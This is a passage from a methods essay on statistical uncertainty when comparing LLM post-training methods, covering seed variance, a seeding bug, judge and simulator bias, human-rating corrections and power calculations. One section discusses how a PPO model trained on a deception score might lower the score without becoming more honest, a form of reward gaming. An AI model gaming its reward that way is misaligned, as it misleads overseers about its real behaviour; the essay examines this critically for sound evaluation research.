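Smaller spreads appear in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which compares eight training algorithms within one software framework, OXRL. The main test is GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Li trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters three times with each of five methods, including IPO and SimPO, which are variants of DPO:

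| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

SFT's worst run beat the best run of every other method in the table, so a study with one run per method would have ranked SFT first whichever seeds it used. The middle of the ranking is less stable. KTO has a lower average than IPO but beats it in three of the nine possible pairings of their runs. DPO beats KTO in two of nine pairings.

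The standard deviations in this table use the usual divisor of R − 1, where R is the number of runs. Li's published values for these methods use R, which makes them 18% smaller with three runs and 29% smaller with two. For DPO on a model with 3 billion parameters, Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points from two runs that scored 16.45% and 12.43%, whereas dividing by R − 1 gives 2.84 points.

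Even a standard deviation of one point between training runs would matter for many published comparisons. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which example conversations best prepare a model for reinforcement learning with tools. After that training, the model prepared with their selection answered 69.75% of 6,431 questions correctly, and a model prepared with a random selection of similar composition answered 68.39%. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of this 1.36-point gap from the evaluation alone is about 0.6 points. If each figure comes from one training run, and runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points and the gap is no longer significant.

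Hu and colleagues gave every reinforcement learning run the same questions in the same order. This removes one source of random difference between the models, but it does not show whether another order would have favoured the other selection.

### When a new seed is not a new training run

In Li's first results, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds because the three runs had produced identical models. OXRL had not passed the seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples, so the sampler used its default seed of 0 every time. Each run also started from the same existing weights, and nothing else in the process was random.

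After fixing the bug, Li retrained the models and got the scores in the table. All five original scores were higher than the new averages, by amounts ranging from 0.15 points for IPO to 4.77 for SimPO. The methods had all used the same order of examples, so one favorable order could have raised all five scores.

The scores for the 7-billion-parameter models date from before the fix, and the published table still shows ±0.0 for three of them. A reader could take this for perfect reliability, but it is what one would expect from several copies of one model. SimPO, the worst of the five methods on the smaller models, came first here with 85.82%, ahead of DPO with 83.85%. If SimPO's spread of about 2.2 points also applied to both methods at the larger size, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.1 points. SimPO's lead over DPO would then be well within chance,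 while its lead of 9.4 points over SFT would still be about three standard errors wide. (The bug also appears in Li's separate test of 20 DPO variants, 12 of which had identical final losses for all five seeds.)

Researchers can catch this kind of error by checking that two seeds lead to different weights, or at least different losses during training.

Evaluation seeds cause a similar confusion even without a bug. An evaluation seed changes the random draws in the dialogues, while a training seed changes the checkpoint. The phrase "averages over five seeds" could refer to either. In the running example, 2,000 dialogues give a standard error of 0.030 with five evaluation seeds and one checkpoint, and 0.016 with five training seeds. The five seeds in Chen and colleagues' test of their customer simulator were evaluation seeds, so the published ±0.2 doesn't include any variation between training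 runs.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the opinions that models expressed after different sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The shaded bands in one of its charts are standard deviations across base models and training sequences. They show how much the results depend on the base model and the recipe, not how much the results vary when researchers repeat one recipe.

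### Three training runs and the t distribution

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, is a closer parallel to comparing dialogue methods. It tested a reinforcement learning method called FACA. Ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations rewards the model only for the final outcome. FACA also rewards or penalizes each stretch of the conversation according to the simulated user's next reaction, such as confirming a proposal or challenging it.

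FACA and an outcome-only control were each trained with three seeds, and every checkpoint was tested once on 818 tasks in nine domains. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the control's average success rates were 34.70%, 34.89% and 34.39%, and FACA's were 39.37%, 41.22% and 41.14%. Matching the runs by seed gives gains of 4.67, 6.33 and 6.75 points. Their mean is 5.92 and their standard deviation is 1.10, so the standard error of the mean is 1.10/√3 = 0.64.

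Multiplying this by 1.96 would give an interval from 4.7 to 7.2, which is too narrow, because three observations determine a standard deviation only to within about half of its value. For normally distributed gains, intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain only 81% of the time. With 4.30, the t distribution's multiplier for three observations, the interval is:

5.92 ± 4.30 × 0.64 = 3.2 to 8.6

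The interval is wide but lies well above zero. The same calculation for a 14B model, where the gains were 8.62, 10.14 and 11.91 points, gives an interval from 6.1 to 14.3. Matching runs by seed isn't essential here, since treating the two sets of 8B runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 3.5 to 8.3.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint only once, so each gain includes chance variation from the evaluation as well as from training. This isn't a problem for the interval, which should include both. To measure σ(run) alone, they would have had to evaluate each checkpoint several times and subtract the variance between repeated evaluations. The interval leaves out variation from the choice of tasks, which were the same for every run, and from SFT, since all six runs at each model size started from the same SFT checkpoint. A team that repeated the whole recipe, including SFT,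 might see larger differences.

The control runs for the 8B model also show an odd pattern. In seven of the nine domains, the second and third runs differ from the first by equal and opposite numbers of tasks, as in 60, 58 and 62 successes. The totals of 292, 294 and 290 also vary less than repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint usually would. Independent runs would very rarely match this closely, so other researchers have reason to be cautious about using the control's small standard deviation in their own calculations. If that standard deviation understates the true spread, the interval for the gain is also too narrow.

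The t distribution doesn't help when runs occasionally fail, because it assumes roughly normal scores. For the Greek recipe, it gives a 95% interval of 63 to 85 for the average accuracy, which is too wide to be useful. If the true failure rate is one run in three, the average also poorly describes what someone using the recipe would get, and the individual scores are more informative.

### Unequal tuning and the best checkpoint

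Repeating training runs with different random seeds shows how much results vary by chance, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison. A training method includes its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If a team tries 20 settings for its new method and only one for the baseline, more seeds will measure the gap between the methods more precisely, even if the gap comes entirely from the extra tuning.

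Giving every method the same settings is only a partial solution. Li used one learning rate for all eight algorithms, and defends default settings for the DPO variants by arguing that practitioners use them. This prevents a researcher from favouring one method, but a shared learning rate can suit some algorithms better than others, so the ranking could change if each algorithm had its best settings. A fairer approach is to give each method the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on scenarios that aren't in the final test, and then train the final checkpoints with new seeds, because the winning trial run probably scored well partly by luck.

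Choosing the best of several runs causes a related bias. In the running example, suppose that A and B are equally good, and that the team trains A once and B five times but reports only B's best result. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. The observed scores have a standard deviation of about 0.022, because sampling only 400 dialogues adds a little to the between-run standard deviation of 0.02. B would therefore lead by about 0.025 on average, nearly as much as the 0.03 the team observed. The selected checkpoint would keep about 0.021 of that lead on new dialogues, but this would not be an advantage of the method. The other 0.004 would disappear in a second test.

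In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at early stages of *pre-training*, the initial training on a large body of text. For a model that had seen only 4 billion tokens, two seeds produced nearly identical training rewards but very different results on GSM8K. One checkpoint improved substantially. The other hardly improved with one attempt per problem, and got worse with 32 attempts. The paper openly reports that its main results for these early models come from the favourable seeds.

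Those results show that reinforcement learning can work at this stage, but not how well it works on average, and someone who tries it once might get the bad outcome. Because the training rewards were similar, a team couldn't have recognized the bad run without testing it on new problems.

The same bias arises within a single run, because training software usually saves many checkpoints. If a team picks the one with the highest test score, it partly selects for luck. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by using the checkpoint from step 120 for every run in every domain. A team can instead choose the best checkpoint on separate scenarios, as long as it follows the same rule for both methods.

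### The cost of repeated training

The main objection to repeating training runs is that they are expensive. Zhao and colleagues' method generated 15,360 conversations in each training run, compared with 818 tasks in an evaluation, and each additional run would have to generate as many again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest single-run effect reliably, which they couldn't afford. If reviewers required five runs of every method, only well-funded groups could publish comparisons of large models.

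The objection is weaker for small models. Li estimates that about 240 training runs and their evaluation cost $705. One SFT run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on a single GPU. At that scale, there is little excuse for only one run per method. For larger models, researchers have several cheaper options, each with a weakness.

The easiest option is to make a narrower claim. A team can write that its checkpoint of B outscored its checkpoint of A, and the paired standard error of 0.015 fully supports that comparison. This is the right claim for a company choosing which of two finished models to release, because its customers will talk only to that checkpoint. It is much less useful in a research paper, whose readers want to apply the method to their own models and data and can't count on repeating any luck in the original run. Narrowing the claim in the results section also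 has little effect if the team still presents B as a better method in the title and abstract.

Another option is to repeat training only for the leading methods. If one method trails by 15 points, as SimPO did behind SFT in Li's test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, extra runs are unlikely to change its position, so the money is better spent on the leaders. But the team has to identify the leaders from single runs, which can mislead. In the running example, a method that is truly 0.03 better would score below its rival about 18% of the time with one run each. The Greek recipe could have been eliminated if its only run had been the one that scored 68.7. The leaders' first scores are also likely to be too high, because the team selected the leaders on those scores, so the final averages should use only the new runs.

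A team can also measure the variation on a smaller model and assume that the large one varies about as much, but there is little evidence that it does. In Li's results, DPO's standard deviation was 0.75 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.84 with 3 billion. The second figure comes from just two runs, so it can't establish that larger models are less stable, but it doesn't support assuming equal variation either. Small pilots can also exaggerate the variation. Bansal and colleagues found a dependence on seeds after 4 billion tokens of pre-training that had disappeared by 10 billion.

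Pilots are even less reliable for choosing the better method, since SimPO ranked last among Li's five methods on the small models but first on the largest. They can still check the training software with little compute. A few short runs with different seeds would have exposed the bug in OXRL before Li trained any of the 7-billion-parameter models.

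## Variation and bias from the simulated user and the judge

Suppose the team in the running example trains five checkpoints with each method, and B stays ahead. The standard error still doesn't account for the choice of user simulator and judge, because every dialogue uses the same ones. A different choice of either could shrink, widen or reverse B's lead.

Researchers can't detect this problem from the scores alone. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026), who is not one of the DIAL researchers, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. On 180 answers, the judge got 4.7% of the marks wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was nearly the same for the judge's marks (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523), so the errors could not be detected from it. With one judge and one set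 of instructions, researchers can't use the data to separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers.

### What cancels in a difference

The score of a dialogue can be written as a sum of four parts:

y = q + b + g + e

Here q is the score that people would give, b is a shift that affects every dialogue equally, g is an extra shift that depends on the training method, and e is random noise. Averaging each method's dialogues and subtracting gives:

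ȳ_B − ȳ_A = (q̄_B − q̄_A) + (g_B − g_A) + (ē_B − ē_A)

The noise e includes variation in the judge's scores for the same transcript. This variation is already part of the spread of the scores, so the standard error includes it, and sampling more dialogues reduces its effect. In the running example, a judge whose repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 would account for 0.0025 of the repeat variance of 0.03.

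The common shift b cancels in the difference, but a lenient judge doesn't always add a constant. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. If a fraction p of the points is present, such a judge gives a score of 0.104 + 0.895p. Differences between methods then shrink by about a tenth, because the worse method has more missing points for the judge to accept by mistake.

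The method-specific part, g_B − g_A, neither cancels nor shrinks with more dialogues. Suppose that B is truly better by 0.01 and that the judge favours its style by another 0.02. The expected difference is then 0.03, and the paired 95% interval narrows around that wrong value:

| Scenarios, with 4 dialogues per method in each | Half-width of the 95% interval | How often the interval contains the true 0.01 |
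|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.015 | 25% |
| 1,600 | 0.007 | Almost never |

A simulator can cause the same kind of error. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better product in 80% of the conversations where it is recommended, and the other product in 20%. The old assistant recommends each equally often, so half of its conversations end in a sale. Developers label the recorded conversations by outcome and train a simulator to play a customer with a given label. Half of the simulated customers are then buyers from the start, whatever the assistant recommends.

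A new assistant that always recommends the better product would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones. The simulation would show no improvement over the old assistant, even though the true improvement is 30 points, however many dialogues the developers sample. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose several remedies, the simplest of which is to give the simulator only facts settled before the conversation, such as the customer's budget or patience.

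### How much uncertainty a single judge hides

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this by varying parts of the evaluation that researchers usually keep fixed. One test used AILuminate, a benchmark of whether a model's replies are safe. Messing took 141 replies from four models and had three judges score them under several wordings of the judging instructions, with repeats. A statistical model then divided the variance of the average score among its sources:

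| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| How strict each judge is overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| All other sources together | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. Three judges are too few to tell us much about judges in general, but it is somewhat reassuring that the total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

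In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A researcher would have to multiply them by 2.1 to 3.3 to include the missing sources of variation.

Messing also checked coverage on 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Three judges scored every pair under five wordings, and Messing used the average over all combinations as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording covered that value reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Coverage fell because, as in the invented example above, the interval narrows as pairs are added but the judge's deviation from the panel stays the same.

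These figures describe the error in a single average, so they overstate the problem for a comparison of two methods. The largest item in the table, overall strictness, mostly cancels when the same judge scores both methods. Disagreement over particular replies may not cancel, because that 16.7% would include any preference a judge has for one of the four models that wrote the replies. Messing notes that the analysis doesn't isolate such preferences.

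### Rotating the judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, come from the group that built the DIAL simulator, and they provide the scores needed to see these preferences. Five language models answered the questions in two benchmarks, and the same five models judged all the answers. One benchmark, MindEval, consists of 50 simulated ten-turn mental health sessions scored from 1 to 5. The table shows how each judge scored two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2:

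| Judge | Claude | GPT | Claude − GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.86 | 4.04 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.67 | 4.51 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.05 | 3.76 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | 3.95 | +0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.84 | 3.39 | +1.45 |

Every score in the table has a 95% interval of ±0.16 or less, but the gap between the two models ranges from −0.18 to +1.45 depending on the judge. Claude's lead is largest when Claude is the judge, which suggests that it prefers its own style, but GPT also scored Claude higher. The five gaps average 0.50, with a 95% interval of about ±0.78 if the judges are treated as a sample from a larger population. That four of the five judges preferred Claude is therefore weak evidence that another judge would.

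Having all five judges score every dialogue multiplies the cost by five. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend assigning judges in rotation, so that each dialogue gets one judge and each judge scores the same number of dialogues. To see why this helps, let the panel have P judges, and suppose that J of them, chosen at random, score every dialogue. The judges' differences in strictness then add this term to the squared standard error:

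(σ²(judge) / J) × (P − J) / (P − 1)

With one judge, the term is σ²(judge), and adding scenarios or dialogues does not reduce it. On the other benchmark, MT-Bench, which has 80 questions scored from 1 to 10, σ²(judge) was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, while all other sources contributed 0.016. The standard error was about 0.13 without the judge term and 0.60 with it.

The term is zero when the whole panel scores every dialogue. Rotation also removes it, because each judge's deviation from the panel average enters the total equally often and the deviations sum to zero. Rotation covers five times as many dialogues as the whole panel does with the same number of judge calls.

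Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on rankings by repeatedly drawing subsets of their MT-Bench data, with five judge calls per question. With a single judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of the draws. This fell to 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each dialogue, 27% with all five judges scoring one dialogue, and 20% with rotation.

The running example has four dialogues per scenario, so a team could use four judges and have each score one dialogue from each method in every scenario. This requires no more scores than using one judge, and the team can also calculate B's lead separately for each judge. Each of those leads would have a standard error of about 0.026, so the team could detect only large disagreements between judges.

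Rotation can only recover the panel's average opinion. If all the judges prefer long replies, the average will too.

### Swapping the simulated user

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Based on the spread over three runs, this gap is about 3.2 standard errors. This is fairly strong evidence that the choice of simulated user affects the success rate, though somewhat weaker because the gap is the largest of six possible ones.

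They also recruited people to play the customer on 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are similar, but there were larger errors in both directions on subsets of the tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Selection probably explains some of the first gap, since a task that the agent failed five times out of five can have a true success rate well above zero, but it doesn't explain the second gap.

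The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so real users are not a single target for simulation either.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages as the customer were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages.

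These gaps show that success rates depend on the user, but a shift that raises both methods equally wouldn't affect their difference. Whether a simulator changes the order of two methods can only be seen by testing several models with several users, and here the evidence is thinner:

- *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the order reversed. Its authors trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one, then tested both agents with both simulators. Each agent won with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. There was only one training run per agent, and the gaps were within the variation between evaluation rounds, so the paper doesn't treat the pattern as stable.
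- In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle a user's emotions, two simulators each gave a higher score to the model they were built on. With those self-scores excluded, their rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking.
- *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much agents gain from a person's participation. On 60 tasks, the gain was positive with every simulator tested, although its size varied.

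If a team first tests a method with the simulator used to train it, the result is worth taking seriously but may be biased. The method may have learned patterns specific to that simulator, which would put a method trained another way at a disadvantage.

In the DIAL study, Zhu and colleagues calculated the correlation across 14 chatbot configurations between the rate of problems in simulated conversations and the rate with real users. The correlation was 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user, 0.82 with their best simulator, and 0.80 when they pooled four of their own simulators. With only 14 configurations, the 95% interval for the 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. Even the best simulator could therefore rank two chatbots with similar problem rates in the wrong order.

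### Three simulators, or one named simulator

Suppose that the team in the running example repeats its whole evaluation with two more simulators. B's lead was +0.03 with the original one, and it is +0.05 and −0.01 with the others (invented numbers). The mean is 0.023 and the standard deviation is 0.031. With three observations the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval is:

0.023 ± 4.30 × 0.031/√3 = 0.023 ± 0.076

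The interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.10. Random variation in the dialogues alone would give the three leads a standard deviation of only about 0.012, so most of the spread probably comes from the simulators. Narrowing the interval would therefore take more simulators, since more dialogues would hardly help.

Like scenarios, simulators are rarely a random sample. Researchers pick a few well-known models, often from the same companies and trained on similar text, so the ±0.08 is only a rough guide. Researchers usually choose judges deliberately too, which is why Messing treats them as fixed.

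A team can legitimately measure results for one fixed, named simulator if it says that it is doing so. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user for every model it tests. The developers chose it after five experts rated the realism of six candidates without knowing which was which. A fixed simulator makes results comparable, which is all a developer needs to find out whether today's checkpoint is better than yesterday's. For the average over exactly the three simulators above, the interval would be only about ±0.02, because the differences between them would no longer count as sampling error.

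The narrow target has two weaknesses. First, a later team may be unable to repeat the test because companies retire models. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, had considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it was retired in October 2025. Second, the test covers only one simulated customer, while someone deploying a sales assistant wants to know about real customers.

### When the metric was also the training reward

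A judge's bias is most likely to mislead when a method was trained on that judge's scores. In the house-selling study, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the PPO model to lower its deception score, and it later beat the other methods on that same score.

PPO therefore clearly learned to lower the score. How much less deceptive people would find it is a separate question. Reinforcement learning increases whatever earns reward, including behaviour that improves the score without making the seller more honest. The raw formula offers a possible example, because it divides the change in the buyer's beliefs by the number of messages the seller sent. A seller who misleads the buyer equally badly but takes eight messages instead of four gets half the raw score. (The later rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 may remove this effect.)

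Abdulhai and colleagues had good grounds for choosing the metric, because of the five they compared, it had the highest correlation (0.79) with the ratings that 20 annotators gave to 60 dialogues. But that correlation leaves about 38% of the variance in the human ratings unexplained, and training can exploit the cases where the metric differs from human ratings. The metric may therefore work less well on dialogues from a model trained to score well on it than on ordinary dialogues.

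The overlap affects some comparisons more than others. PPO and REINFORCE both trained on the deception score, so the gap between them is a reasonable test of which algorithm optimizes it better. Plain SFT did not train on the score, so part of PPO's lead over SFT could come from that difference. Even a very small standard error would not rule this out, because it would show only that the average score was measured precisely.

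Using a different metric, judge and simulator for the final test would give a more independent check. The study's other four deception metrics would help, although a language model computes them too and may miss the same things. The strongest check is to have people rate dialogues from the trained models.

### Correcting the judge with human ratings

Human ratings are still needed when rules written in code do the scoring. In Zhou and colleagues' study, users rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-Bench's automatic check, and they rated a third of the conversations that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

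Having people rate every dialogue is expensive, but a random subset is enough to estimate the judge's bias. For each scenario, let j be B's lead according to the judge and h its lead according to people who read the same dialogues. The judge scores all N scenarios and people rate m of them. The corrected lead is:

(mean of j over all N) + (mean of h − j over the m rated scenarios)

The second term estimates how much the judge favours A or B, and adding it removes that bias on average. Its squared standard error is:

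SE² = Var(h)/N + Var(h − j) × (1/m − 1/N)

If people rated every scenario, m would equal N and only the first term would remain. The second term is the uncertainty added by rating fewer. It is small when people and the judge usually agree on B's lead. A judge that consistently scores one method too high adds nothing to it, because a constant bias has no variance.

Suppose that people rate 25 of the 100 scenarios in the running example and put B's lead 0.02 lower than the judge does, on average. The corrected lead is 0.01. With invented variances of 0.023 for h and 0.010 for h − j, the standard errors are:

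| Scenarios rated by people | Corrected lead | Human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The standard error was 0.015 using the judge's scores alone and 0.023 after the correction. The correction therefore removes a possible bias but widens the interval, which here runs from about −0.04 to 0.06. Having the judge score 10,000 scenarios instead of 100 would only lower the corrected standard error to 0.020, because only 25 scenarios would still have human ratings. If the judge's scores agreed poorly with people's and h − j had a variance of 0.03, the corrected standard error would be 0.034, and the team would do better to ignore the judge's scores.

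The people who rate the dialogues shouldn't know which method produced them, and the team must choose the scenarios for human review at random. If it sends only strange-looking dialogues, the correction will reflect only the judge's errors on those.

This procedure corrects the judge's errors but not the simulator's, since people would be rating conversations with a simulated user. Correcting the simulator's errors requires people to hold the conversations themselves, and each new conversation adds random variation. With one human conversation per method in each of 25 scenarios, B's lead would have a standard error of about 0.05, and adding the simulated results would not improve the estimate. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. Such a check can expose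 a large error in the simulator, but 25 scenarios are too few to confirm a lead of 0.03.

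## How many dialogues a small difference needs

Before sampling any dialogues, a team can estimate how many it needs to confirm a lead of 0.03. It works out how small the standard error must be to detect that difference, then finds a design that achieves it.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The *power* of a study is the probability that its result will be statistically significant if there is a true difference of a given size. By convention, researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a difference of that size.

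Let δ be the true difference and SE its standard error. At the 5% level, a result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 × SE from zero. Over imaginary repeats of the study, the observed difference follows a normal distribution with its centre at δ and a standard deviation of SE. In any normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% of the repeats to be significant, that point has to reach the threshold:

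δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE

δ = 2.80 × SE

This δ is the *minimum detectable difference*. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, so the multiplier is 3.24. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, power is only 50%, because the true difference equals the significance threshold and half of the observed differences fall below it.

In the running example, the paired standard error for the two checkpoints is 0.015 (0.0152 before rounding), so the design with 100 scenarios and 4 dialogues per scenario can detect a difference of about 0.042. If B's checkpoint is truly better by 0.03, the power to detect that difference is only about 51%.

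The value of δ in a power calculation has to come from outside the study's own results, such as from earlier studies or a decision about which differences matter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against calculating power after a study by treating the observed difference as the true one. That calculation only restates the p-value. If p is exactly 0.05, the observed difference is 1.96 standard errors and the calculated power is always 50%.

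### More scenarios or more repeats

With K dialogues per method in each of N scenarios, the squared paired standard error in the example is (0.008 + 0.06/K)/N. Here 0.008 is the variance of B's true advantage across scenarios, and 0.06 is the repeat variance of the two methods added together. Setting δ to 2.80 × SE and solving for N gives:

N = 2.80² × (0.008 + 0.06/K) / δ²

The table applies this to a difference of 0.03. Its costs assume invented prices of $0.50 for a pair of dialogues, one from each method, and either $0 or $5 for each new scenario.

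| Dialogues per scenario | Scenarios needed | Dialogues per method | Cost if scenarios are free | Cost at $5 per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | 593 | $300 | $3,260 |
| 4 | 201 | 804 | $400 | $1,410 |
| 8 | 136 | 1,088 | $540 | $1,220 |
| 16 | 103 | 1,648 | $820 | $1,340 |

If scenarios are free, one dialogue per scenario is cheapest, because a dialogue on a new scenario reduces both sources of variance and a repeat reduces only one. If scenarios are expensive, repeats save money up to a point. The cheapest number is:

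K = √((0.06/0.008) × (cost of a scenario / cost of one dialogue from each method))

At $5 and $0.50 this is about 9. With a fixed list of fewer than 70 scenarios, no number of repeats will give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.03, because repeats don't reduce the between-scenario variance of 0.008.

Even when scenarios are free, the team may still want to run two dialogues per scenario so that it can estimate the repeat variance, which it needs to plan its next study. Running two dialogues in each of 331 scenarios would take only 12% more dialogues than running one in each of 593.

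How much repeats help depends on a ratio that is 0.06/0.008 = 7.5 here but was about 36 for the two training runs that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified. Wang calculates that averaging 36 attempts per task would reduce the detectable difference to about a quarter of its size with one attempt.

Miller gives the general version of the formula for N, with an example in which both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary between repeats. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions, but mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Under those assumptions the variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, so about 730 questions are enough. However, if the models instead gave a single right-or-wrong answer to each question, with the same chances of success, the variance between repeats would raise the number to about 3,600.

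A pilot study can estimate the variances these formulas need, but a pilot with 20 scenarios determines the standard deviation only to within about 16%, and the required number of scenarios only to within about 32%, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a variance larger than the estimate.

For designs without a convenient formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. A program generates a dataset with the assumed variances and true difference, runs the planned test on it, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of these runs that give a significant result in the right direction. Chandrahas's software library offers both a formula and a simulation for right-or-wrong scores.

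All the designs in the table compare two fixed checkpoints. With only one training run per method, the smallest difference we could detect between the training methods themselves is about 0.08, even with unlimited scenarios and dialogues. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take more training runs.

### Why small gaps are so expensive

The difference δ is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of dialogues. The house-selling results of Abdulhai and colleagues show what this means in practice. For independent dialogues without pairing, the number needed per method is:

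n = 2.80² × (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. Using the published values gives:

| Comparison of deception scores | Published gap | Dialogues needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and REINFORCE | 0.09 | about 70 |
| SFT-filtered and KTO (less deception) | 0.03 | about 770 |
| The two KTO variants | 0.01 | about 6,300 |

The last comparison needs about 90 times as many dialogues as the first, which one afternoon of sampling could settle. Even if each KTO variant had 2,400 independent dialogues, a true gap of 0.01 would be statistically significant only about 41% of the time.

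These numbers are based on the assumption that each published gap is the true one, which is optimistic for PPO because luck may have helped it come first in the table. If its true lead over REINFORCE is half the published gap, the comparison needs about 280 dialogues per method.

Pass/fail scores usually need larger samples than graded ones. With one dialogue per method in each scenario, only the scenarios where one method succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference. If these are a share q of all scenarios, the variance of the paired difference is q − δ², where δ is the true difference in pass rates. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points then takes about 2,600 scenarios if q is 30%, and about 860 if q is 10%.

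Bjarnason and colleagues calculated similar requirements for coding agents, using repeated runs of the same 500 tasks. At the median spread they observed, detecting a 2-point gap with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36 runs per agent, or 18,000 attempts. With a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the 2-point gap takes 14 runs instead of 9.

### Significant results from small studies exaggerate

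Low power also distorts the significant results. With a standard error of 0.0152, an observed lead has to be at least 0.030 to be significant. If B's true lead is smaller than that, every significant result in B's favour overstates it. Even when the true lead is 0.03, the significant results include only the upper half of the possible estimates, so on average they overstate the lead.

Suppose that many teams ran the 100 × 4 comparison and kept only their significant results. The average size of the leads they kept would depend surprisingly little on the truth:

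| True lead of B | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant leads | Exaggeration | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6% | 0.036 | 7.2 times | 18% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.037 | 3.7 times | 4% |
| 0.02 | 26% | 0.039 | 1.9 times | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 51% | 0.042 | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 0.042 | 80% | 0.048 | 1.1 times | Almost none |

When one method's true lead over another is 0.03, statistically significant estimates overstate it by about 40% on average. When the true lead is 0.005, they overstate it sevenfold, and nearly one in five has the wrong sign.

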